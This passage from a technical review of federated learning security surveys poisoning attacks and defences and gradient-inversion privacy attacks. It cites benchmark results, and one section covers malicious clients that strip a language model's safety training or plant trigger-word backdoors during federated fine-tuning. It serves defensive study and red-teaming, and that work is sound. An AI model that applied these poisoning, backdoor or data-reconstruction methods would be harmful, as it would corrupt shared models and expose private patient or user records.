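The second correction matters more. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. But that is the chance that the server selects one particular client in all five rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to be selected each round. With ten compromised clients, the chance that the server selects at least one of them in each of five given rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. The attacker can also use any five consecutive rounds, and the first such run would be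 complete after about 20 rounds on average.

### Compromised and fake clients have different prices

Shejwalkar and colleagues based their low estimates of the fraction of clients an attacker could control on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock their operating systems, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one through a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. A team with this access could instead use it to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud. Someone inside the app company might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also take over the server, which is a different threat.

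At $25 a phone, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion and 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. These totals assume that all the app's phones train one model, but Gboard has separate populations. The smallest has an estimated 0.8 million devices, so 0.01% of it is 80 phones, or $2,000 of hardware. A budget of $1 million would buy 40,000 phones, almost 5% of that population once they joined it. Hardware is only part of the cost, and an operator might notice 40,000 new phones in one country. Still, an attacker may be able to afford a percentage of one model's clients that would be unrealistic across the whole app.

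Fake clients are easier to obtain than compromised ones because the attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's device. Cao and Gong note that one computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. In their simulations with 1,000 genuine clients and plain averaging, adding 1% as many fake clients reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing on all three datasets. With the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, adding 10% reduced accuracy on the Purchase dataset by 32 points.

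*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) traces the dispute over percentages to the difference between compromised and fake clients. Some papers assume that attackers compromise less than 1% of real clients, and others assume that they add more than 10% fake ones. To compare the costs, the paper supposes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app and real data. On these assumptions, 100 fake clients cost $100, but 100 compromised clients cost $10,000 because the attacker has to buy 10,000 devices to find them.

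The tests also included a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to the fake clients. Three compromised and 97 fake clients cost $300. The table shows results on CIFAR10 with 1,000 original clients, some of which the attacker could compromise. The server combined updates by taking the median, and attackers made up 20% of all clients. Random guessing would score 10%.

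| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

With data from a single compromised client, the fake clients did almost as much damage as 200 compromised ones, at about an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, and the federation was small. In a federation with a million genuine clients, an attacker would need 250,000 fake ones to make up 20% of the total, costing $250,000 at the same rate.

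Whether fake clients can join depends on how the operator enrols devices. Mozaffari and colleagues think it infeasible to add many of them to Gboard or Siri, but think that federations built on third-party software or social media accounts are exposed. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed there were no fake clients. They wrote that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. Their limits therefore apply to operators that already have such checks. An operator that lets anyone enrol should plan for fake clients to make up 10% or more of all clients.

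### Attackers who gain a whole cohort at once

An attacker who buys or breaks into devices one by one needs more money or effort for each additional device. This is no longer true when a whole cohort shares a flaw or hidden program. Google reported in *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) that criminals had used pre-installed malware to infect more than 10 million devices running Android's open-source software. Google called BadBox 2.0 the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs.

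The Badbox 2.0 botnet's ten million devices would be 1% of a billion clients, ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and a hundred times their limit for model poisoning. The comparison is loose because these devices were not Gboard clients. They lacked Google's security protections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet*, so a federation that required proof of a certified device would probably have rejected them. A federation of cheap televisions or cameras might have no such check. The criminals used the botnet for advertising fraud, which fits the argument that hijacked devices have more profitable uses than poisoning a model.

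How compromised devices are spread across models matters as much as their total number. Suppose an operator trains a separate model for each of 50 countries, with two million devices in each. An attacker who compromises 100,000 devices at random has 0.1% of each country's devices, so a round of 1,000 clients will include one attacker on average. If the same 100,000 devices all belong to a brand sold in only one country, the attacker has 5% of that country's devices and about 50 clients in each of its rounds, while the other 49 models are unaffected. The overall share is 0.1% in both cases, so an operator should work out the attacker's share for each model, and for the largest cohort within it, before deciding what fraction to test.

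### Hospitals and banks

Percentages taken from federations of phones make little sense when the clients are a few organisations. One hospital in a group of ten is already 10% of the clients, and one of the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance is 25%. Selecting clients at random gives no protection, because every member usually takes part in every round. Under federated averaging, a hospital with 60% of the scans has 60% of the weight in the average, whatever its share of the membership.

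Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless regard model poisoning between organisations as impractical. An outside attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there throughout training, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. They point out that the large data breaches in the news were brief and that the attackers stole information rather than altering systems. These are reasonable arguments about likelihood, but no experiment supports them, and a competitor that would gain from a worse shared model has a motive that a stranger lacks.

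One test of data poisoning simulated a federation of 50 organisations, in which a small percentage of the organisations' customers or patients supplied bad records. These individuals were either spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. The effect was negligible, even when the server simply averaged the clients' updates. The test covers dishonest individuals, whose records are a small part of the whole, but not an error that spoils every record at one hospital, such as a mistake by its labelling contractor.

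In these federations, counting members is clearer than quoting percentages. With ten hospitals of equal weight, an operator can test the effect of one faulty member, then of two that share a supplier. The operator can also test four bad hospitals, the most that a majority-based defence could be expected to survive, although a test with 40% bad clients would seem excessive for a population of phones.

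### Whether AI has made break-ins cheaper

The cost estimates above date from 2021 to 2024, and attackers' costs have changed since. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. Attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models and try all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent found and exploited a flaw in how a system handled database queries.

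The change is recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Martin's November article, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), quotes the agency as saying that attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and gain no new capability from the tools. The agency also thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

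None of the attacks that CyberScoop describes involved a federation, so what follows is inference. The argument that breaking into a hospital or bank is too expensive looks weaker than it did in 2021, particularly for members with old or poorly maintained systems. An attacker can get into a federation of ten hospitals through whichever one is easiest to break into. The reported attacks were on organisations' internet-facing systems, so they are much weaker evidence about phones.

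After getting in, a model poisoner also has to find the training software, understand it and stay undetected for many rounds. AI agents may make those steps easier too, but the reported incidents don't show it. An intruder in a hospital's network can still make money sooner by stealing records or demanding a ransom than by damaging a model. Until there is better evidence, operators of hospital federations have reason to include one fully compromised member in their tests, but operators of phone federations have no new reason to assume that attackers control 20% of their clients.

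## What can malicious clients do to the model, and which defences hold?

A red team must cover four kinds of attack, apart from attempts to extract private data. Malicious clients can change labels, send updates that make the model worse overall, plant backdoors, or damage qualities that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as fairness. Each kind leaves different traces, so a defence that stops one may miss another.

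### Label flipping and similarity filtering

The simplest attack gives training examples false labels. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey comes with a benchmark called FLPoison, distinguish three versions, in which the attacker replaces labels at random, reverses their numbering (with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 3 becomes class 6), or gives one class a label of the attacker's choice. The first two lower accuracy in general, while the third could train a model to classify malignant tumours as benign. The attacker needs only the client's own data, because the normal training software turns the false labels into a harmful update.

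Subtler versions also use the shared model, which every client receives. Pravija Raj and colleagues describe one that finds the classes the model represents most similarly and swaps their labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct but alters the examples slightly, so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of another example. Inspecting the labels doesn't reveal this attack, though Pravija Raj and colleagues consider it infeasible on non-IID data.

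Clients with the same false labels push the model in the same direction round after round. To detect this, a defence called FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds and compares every pair of clients by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of their total updates match. It then gives less weight in the average to clients that are too similar. The method assumes that honest clients' data differ, so it can also penalise honest clients with similar data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, average accuracy under data poisoning was 49.9% with FoolsGold and 89.6% with plain averaging. They attribute FoolsGold's poor result to settings that don't carry over from one dataset to another.

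### Untargeted attacks and the rules against outliers

An untargeted attacker can send random noise, or compute an honest update and reverse its sign. Neither requires knowledge of other clients. The resulting update has an unusually large norm or points away from the others, and several aggregation rules aim to remove such updates. The median and the trimmed mean, described earlier, treat each parameter separately, while the rules below compare whole updates. In these rules, n is the number of clients in the round and f is the number the operator assumes are malicious.

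- Krum gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model, and the server ignores the rest. The rule requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.
- Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores.
- FLTrust uses trusted reference data. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update, Δ₀. Client i receives the weight Sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)), where cos is the cosine similarity, so an update that points away from the reference counts for nothing. The server rescales each update to the length of Δ₀ and takes the weighted average:

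Σᵢ Sᵢ (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ / Σᵢ Sᵢ

Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters, the second of which matters only for children's scans. Three general hospitals send (+0.2, 0), (+0.3, 0) and (+0.1, 0). A children's hospital sends (+0.2, +0.9). These four honest updates average (+0.2, +0.225). The fifth hospital is malicious and sends either a large update, (−30, −30), or a small one, (0, −0.3). The table shows how the second parameter changes, when it should rise by 0.225.

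| Rule | Large attack | Small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5.82 | +0.12 |
| Norm clipping at length 1 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0 | 0 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1, m = 4 | +0.225 | −0.075 |
| FLTrust, no children in the reference data | +0.013 | +0.013 |

Under the large attack, the median sorts the values −30, 0, 0, 0 and +0.9 and takes the middle one, which is 0. The attacker has no influence, but neither does the children's hospital. The median would still be 0 if the hospital sent +90, so the model learns nothing about the second parameter from the hospital's scans.

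Multi-Krum keeps the children's hospital under the large attack, because the attacker's score is over 3,600 and the hospital's is only 1.63. Under the small attack, the attacker's score is only 0.23, so Multi-Krum keeps the attacker and discards the children's hospital, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Plain averaging and clipping come closest to the honest result in this case. FLTrust excludes the attacker both times, but its result depends on the server's reference data. If that data included children's scans and produced a reference update of (+0.2, +0.225), the parameter would rise by about 0.09 instead of 0.013.

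### Attacks that hide within the normal spread

The small attack works because honest updates vary and the attacker stays within that variation. Zhang and colleagues describe several systematic ways to do this. In one, A Little Is Enough, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter and sends μ − zσ. The attacker chooses the largest z that still leaves enough honest clients further out than the malicious ones, so that the median falls on a malicious value.

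The size of z depends on how many clients the attacker has. In a round of 50 clients, a majority is 26. An attacker with 24 clients needs two of the 26 honest ones to lie further from the mean than its own updates, which under a normal distribution allows a z of about 1.4. An attacker with ten clients needs 16 of the 40 honest ones, and z drops to about 0.25.

Other attacks in this group exploit particular features of the defences:

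- Min-Max looks for the most harmful update whose distance from every honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest ones. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances.
- The Fang attack, named after its first author, uses knowledge of the aggregation rule, or a guess at it. In the version against Krum, it searches for the largest harmful step that Krum would still select.
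- Inner product manipulation sends a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. Many robust rules guarantee a result close to the honest average but not one that points the same way.
- Mimic copies one honest client. Each copy is a legitimate update, but together they give that client's data too much influence.

Most of these attacks require knowledge of the honest updates. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the upload deadline. An attacker can instead estimate the normal spread of honest updates from those its own clients would have sent. The attacks leave faint traces, as malicious updates may resemble one another or arrive late. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, the Fang attack took 97 times as long as ordinary training.

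### Backdoors

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it. In BadNets, the basic method, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images, relabels them as the target class, and trains on them together with clean data. The attacker must control the client's data but needs no knowledge of other clients. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes, so an operator who doesn't know the trigger has little sign of the backdoor in the finished model.

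An edge-case backdoor uses rare inputs as the trigger instead of an added pattern. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the attacker might mislabel digits from old Swedish documents, whose handwriting differs from the normal training set. Few honest clients hold similar examples that would correct the error, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain any.

A distributed backdoor splits the trigger among several clients. Four clients might each train on one corner of a pattern, and the attacker later presents the whole pattern to the finished model. An investigator who examines one client's data would find only a fragment of the trigger.

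Backdoors tend to fade once the attacker leaves, because honest training overwrites them. The Neurotoxin attack is designed to make them last by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely change. Most of the magnitude of an honest update is concentrated in a small number of parameters, which leaves many others for the attacker to use. To find these, the attacker needs the recent changes in the shared model, which a client can calculate if it receives the model repeatedly. The attack leaves a trace in the form of changes to parameters that normally change little.

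Norm clipping does little against a backdoor update of ordinary length. FLAME groups updates by the angle between them and discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to their median length, and adds random noise to remove what remains of the backdoor. Like median aggregation, it depends on honest clients sending similar updates.

### Damage that an accuracy test misses

Some attackers weaken the model's resistance to manipulated inputs without reducing its accuracy on ordinary ones. In an evasion attack, someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. Clients can guard against this with adversarial training, which adds such altered images, correctly labelled, to their training data. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, showed that a single client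 could undo this protection by replacing the shared model with one that lacked it.

In the first of four tests, adversarial training had raised accuracy on altered images from 0.6% to 42.7%, and the attack cut it to 0.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy and the attack reversed that effect. Ordinary accuracy rose in three of the four tests, so an operator tracking only that figure would have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

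The single attacker in these tests already had an unprotected model. Kim, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they also show how a few clients can produce such a model by retraining the shared model on mislabelled altered images. They report that the attack gets past many practical defences, though median aggregation stops the version that relies on model replacement. An operator can detect the damage by testing every checkpoint on both ordinary and altered inputs.

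Malicious clients can also attack a model's fairness to groups. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious clients that reverse a sensitive attribute, such as sex, throughout their training records. Some or all of them also add noise to their updates to lower accuracy. They need no information from honest clients.

Li and colleagues measure unfairness in two ways. The first is the difference between two groups in the share who receive a favourable prediction. If a model approves loans for 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. The second is calculated the same way, but only among people who deserve a favourable prediction, such as applicants who would repay.

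Li and colleagues' defence, GuardFed, builds on FLTrust. The server keeps a small clean dataset, enlarges it with synthetic records, and gives each client a trust score that combines its distance from a reference model with the fairness of its predictions. The server averages only the updates from clients that score above a threshold. They report that GuardFed preserved both accuracy and fairness in their tests, while existing defences failed against the combined attack. But the server must hold records that include the sensitive attribute, which some operators may not be allowed to collect.

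### The FLPoison benchmark

Papers that propose a defence usually test it against a few attacks that the authors chose. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. They used two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR10), two training procedures (one local step per round or several), and IID or non-IID data, which makes 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. For the non-IID runs, they drew each client's mix of classes at random, so one client might hold mostly cats and another mostly lorries. Every client took part in every round.

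The table gives mean results across the attacks and settings for plain averaging and eight defences. A good defence keeps accuracy high and attack success low. The targeted attacks are label flipping and the backdoors. DnC (divide and conquer) finds the direction in which updates differ most and discards the updates furthest out along it.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR10 |
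|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

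FLTrust did best against untargeted attacks, but on CIFAR10 targeted attacks still succeeded against it almost half the time. Krum and Multi-Krum were the best defences against targeted attacks on CIFAR10, but did worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum or Multi-Krum where data poisoning is the concern and FLAME where model poisoning is. FLTrust had the advantage of reference data from the same distribution as the clients' data, and an operator may find such data hard to obtain.

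Averaged over all the defences, random noise, sign reversal and the Fang attack were the most damaging untargeted attacks. Some of those defences do little to stop large updates, which may explain why methods as crude as noise and sign reversal ranked so high, so an operator needs the result for its own defence. BadNets was the strongest targeted attack, succeeding 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR10, compared with 52% and 26% for Neurotoxin. Zhang and colleagues think the simple backdoors did well because they need little tuning.

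Non-IID data weakened most defences. In the MNIST runs with one local step, these were the average accuracies under untargeted attack:

| Defence | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Without an attack, non-IID data lowered accuracy by only about three points. Attacks that hide within the normal spread of honest updates benefited most from non-IID data. Under Min-Max, one such attack, accuracy averaged over the defences was 87.2% on IID data and 27.6% on non-IID data. Honest updates differ more on non-IID data, so a malicious update can deviate further without standing out.

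Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, though some of their own results are better than that suggests. On CIFAR10 with several local steps, under untargeted attack, the median did less than one point worse on non-IID data than on IID data, DnC about one point worse and Multi-Krum about two. Neither the good nor the bad results carry over reliably to other ways of dividing data among clients, so an operator has to test with its own division.

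Some defences also weaken as the share of malicious clients grows. When Zhang and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 48% on MNIST, average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by only about one with FLTrust or DnC.

### XFED and attackers who do not coordinate

Many of the hidden attacks assume that malicious clients share information in every round. This takes a control server and network traffic, which a defender may notice. In the *XFED* attack, each compromised device runs the same malicious program without communicating with the others or having any information about the server's defence.

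Each malicious device first computes an honest update, then adds a push in a harmful direction, for example opposite to that update. It estimates how large a push will go undetected from how far the shared model moved between past rounds, because those movements reflect the size of the honest updates that the server accepted. The malicious updates differ from one another because each device starts from its own data.

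The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this version of the attack removed when 20% of clients were malicious, averaged over the last tenth of training. The EMNIST test, which uses handwritten characters, simulated 50,000 clients, and the server selected 500 of them per round.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
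| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 | 10.1 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

FLAME, one of the better defences in FLPoison, offered almost no protection against the uncoordinated attack, which caused a 79-point drop on MNIST, compared with 34 points for the coordinated Min-Max attack. A defence's ranking against 15 known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle a new one.

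*XFED* found that FLTrust held up best, but its accuracy on shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the reference data was less balanced between classes. The paper recommends FLTrust where the server can collect a small trusted dataset, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

They also dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is robust enough for real systems. But the lowest malicious share they tested was 1%, a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for altered updates. The new attack broke FLAME, FoolsGold and three other defences on MNIST with 5% of clients malicious. That is alarming for a federation in which malware could infect every device of one model, but it doesn't show what an attacker controlling one phone in 10,000 could do.

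### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model to their own documents or conversations. Sending billions of parameters back and forth would be slow, so clients usually train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original model, train small matrices added to it, and send only the changes to those matrices.

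Malicious clients can use federated fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with honest clients, whose training data was ordinary conversations, and malicious clients, whose data was harmful examples. They then gave the model harmful requests and had an automated judge rate the safety of its answers.

| Malicious clients | Safety score |
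|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| 20% | 20.8 |
| 30% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 7.7 |

In the same experiment, a standard score for general usefulness rose slightly, from 2.7 with no malicious clients to 3.2 when 20% of clients were malicious, so an operator who checked only usefulness would have seen no sign of the attack.

With 30% of clients malicious, the usual defences made little difference. The safety score was 20.6 with Multi-Krum, 18.5 with FLAME, 18.1 with FoolsGold and 11.4 with the trimmed mean, which was worse than plain averaging. Tao and colleagues' own defence raised the score to between 66 and 77, depending on the version. A simple classifier, trained beforehand on labelled honest and malicious LoRA updates, estimates how likely each client is to be malicious, and the defence reduces that client's weight accordingly.

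This is a large improvement, but it has two weaknesses. The operator needs examples of malicious updates in advance, and an attacker with a different aim may produce updates that don't resemble them. The highest-scoring version also relies on a second set of updates that each client trains only for inspection, and a client that controls its own software could fake these.

Poisoning can also exploit safety training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studies attacks that use a model's refusals to make it biased. In its federated test, each client held 500 instruction examples, 3% of which taught safe behaviour. The unattacked model had a safety score of 95. When 20% of clients were malicious, safety and helpfulness began to decline, partly because poisoned examples had replaced honest ones.

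A backdoor can get in even if every client is honest, because clients may train on public or purchased text that someone has poisoned at the source. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* by spreading poisoned examples across ten honest clients' data, using either nonsense strings or the ordinary word "Firstly" as the trigger. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, on two small language models and two sets of questions. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time.

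Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, so the abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too broad. Both defences failed once a majority of clients were affected, which would happen if most members of a consortium bought poisoned text from the same supplier.

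Zhao and colleagues also found that poisoned updates stand out most early in training. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the affected clients have little more to add, so their updates look like everyone else's. Tao and colleagues' classifier also became less reliable in later rounds, and two of its three versions stop updating the clients' weights after an early stage. An operator that starts monitoring late may therefore miss the best evidence.

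Researchers are still proposing new defences for this setting. *ProtegoFed* (2026) has honest clients clean their own datasets using information shared across the federation. *FedGraph* (2026) changes how the server combines the updates, and describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

### Why most platforms offer no defence

Few of these rules have reached the software that organisations use. Of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey, 11 list no defence against poisoning. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the open-source Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan, a stricter related rule. Chen and colleagues classify six of the 14 as simulation-only tools. Of the eight meant for real deployments, two list a defence. Operators can add their own defences, so these figures don't show how many federations run unprotected.

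Chen and colleagues say practitioners have left these defences out because they are complicated to implement, require a lot of computation, and may need extra infrastructure. These reasons come from the researchers, not from operators.

Computing time could explain why platforms leave out DeepSight, but not why they leave out norm clipping. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, the median, Krum and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which itself takes very little computation. DnC took 735 times as long as averaging, and DeepSight, which compares the models' predictions on thousands of random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

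The infrastructure problem is harder to solve. FLTrust needs clean data on the server, which *XFED* describes as a violation of a basic principle of federated learning. The median and Krum need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Seven of the 14 platforms list secure aggregation as a feature, so an operator that wants to combine it with either defence has to use more elaborate cryptography or give up one of the two.

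Chen and colleagues also question whether the danger justifies heavy defences. They tested six backdoor attacks on plain averaging, with 100 clients that differed in data, computing power and connection quality, and measured each attack's average success over the last tenth of training. The attacks had all looked strong under ideal conditions, but their results became erratic with these varied clients. On hospital records, the edge-case backdoor kept working while three others were much weaker. On shopping records, the distributed backdoor succeeded at one proportion of malicious clients but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

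They advise operators to measure the risk with their own clients before choosing a defence, rather than simply adopt the one with the best published results, and to watch for unstable or falling accuracy. Watching accuracy is sensible for untargeted attacks and clumsy backdoors, but it doesn't help with an edge-case backdoor or a loss of safety training, which can leave ordinary accuracy intact.

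For a federation of phones, clipping is a reasonable minimum. In a federation of a few hospitals, honest members may treat very different patients, so a majority rule could exclude the updates from the children's hospital in the example above. Hospitals may be better placed than a keyboard company to assemble a small reference dataset, but it would need to include the patients whom only one member treats.

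## What can an exercise reveal about the privacy of clients' data?

Even honest clients can expose private records, because they calculate their updates from those records and an attacker may be able to work backwards. Privacy exercises usually try two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether a client trained on it. If all the training records came from cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover all or part of a record from the updates or the model.

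### How an update gives away a record

The leak is easiest to see in a model with one linear layer that trains on one example. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a risk score ŷ from three measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let ℓ be the model's error and δ = ∂ℓ/∂ŷ the rate at which the error changes with the prediction. The chain rule gives:

∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = δxⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

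The gradient for each weight is the patient's corresponding measurement xⱼ multiplied by δ, and the gradient for b is δ. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives xⱼ, unless δ is zero.

The server receives an update rather than a gradient, but after a single plain training step, the update is the gradient multiplied by minus the client's learning rate, as *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out, and the learning rate cancels in the division. For a patient with measurements (0.7, 0.2, 1), a δ of −0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the hospital's update is (+0.028, +0.008, +0.04) for the weights and +0.04 for b. Anyone who divides the first three numbers by the fourth recovers the patient's measurements.

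For more complex networks, attackers usually rely on trial and error. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this method, gradient matching, to a 2019 paper and write it as a search for the guess (x, y) that minimises:

d(∇ℓ(x, y), ∇ℓ(x*, y*))

Here x* and y* are the client's real input and label, and d measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker often starts with random noise as a guess, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the client's. An attack on an image repeats the last two steps about 10,000 times.

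### What batches, local steps and secure aggregation change

Training on several records at once mixes them. Suppose the hospital adds a second patient, with measurements (0.3, 0.8, 0) and a δ of +0.2. The same division gives (1.1, −0.4, 2), which matches neither patient and lies outside the possible range.

Real layers have many outputs, and each mixes the records differently, so the attacker has more equations. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAGER, an earlier attack on text, exploits this by checking whether each token (a word or part of a word) could have contributed to the mixture. The check stops working once the batch has about as many tokens as there are numbers in the model's representation of each token, because every token then passes.

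Several local steps also make the attack harder. The server sees the model's parameters only before and after local training. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the update is then a sum of gradients from different versions of the model, so an attack that treats it as one gradient from the starting model becomes less accurate with each step.

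Having clients train for several steps before sending an update is weak protection for text. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructed film reviews from updates to GPT-2, a small, older language model. On a measure of shared words where 100 is a perfect match, the reconstructions scored 99.1 when clients made two passes over their data and 95.7 when they made 20. With ten passes and a tenth of the learning rate, the score was 99.8, presumably because the model hardly changed between steps. For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) found multi-step updates harder to attack in general, but one of its methods improved as clients took more steps.

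Secure aggregation hides each client's update but not the total. *Federated Art Chase* shows that when every client takes one plain gradient step, the change in the shared model gives the server the gradient of all the clients' pooled examples. In effect, secure aggregation makes the batch larger and hides which client a recovered record came from. This helps less in smaller federations. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

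### Server, client or outsider

Most published attacks assume the attacker is the server. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses what it receives, from a malicious one, which alters the model it sends so that clients' updates leak more. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a malicious server and assumes that clients train whatever model they receive without checking it. If clients compared fingerprints of their downloads, they would notice if the server had altered the model for only one of them, but not if it had sent everyone the same altered model.

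An outsider might intercept the traffic between a client and the server, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) assumes. Encrypting the connection prevents this. Outsiders who can use the finished model can also attack it, and CDEI notes that this risk exists with or without federated learning.

Another client is better placed than an outsider to infer a client's data. It receives the shared model at the start of each round, so it can calculate how the model changed, and it knows its own contribution to that change. Until recently, a client could do little with this information, because averaging the clients' updates mixes so many records.

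### Recovering other clients' sentences from the average

In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an ordinary client can recover other clients' sentences word for word. The attacker trains honestly and sends honest updates. With c clients of equal weight, it multiplies the average gradient by c, subtracts its own gradient and divides by c − 1, which leaves the average of the others. It then repeats four steps:

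1. Find the words. In many language models, each token has its own row of numbers in the input layer, and only the rows of tokens in the training text receive a gradient. These rows give the attacker a list of the words used, but not their order.
2. Build candidate sentences one token at a time, keeping those that fit both the gradient of the output layer and normal language.
3. Check each candidate by computing the gradient it would have produced. A genuine sentence should appear in the observed gradient with about the same strength at several of its words.
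4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In the main test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences in its first pass and another 49 after the subtractions, with no false ones. The paper's main result is that the attack recovered 80.2% of sentences from averages holding up to four times as many tokens as DAGER's limit. The attack also needs little computation, taking 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor with 16 sentences per client.

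Three earlier methods, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no sentence exactly. Exact matching is a somewhat unfair test of DAGER, which cannot recover a sentence's last token. But the new attack also did better on partial matches in almost all settings.

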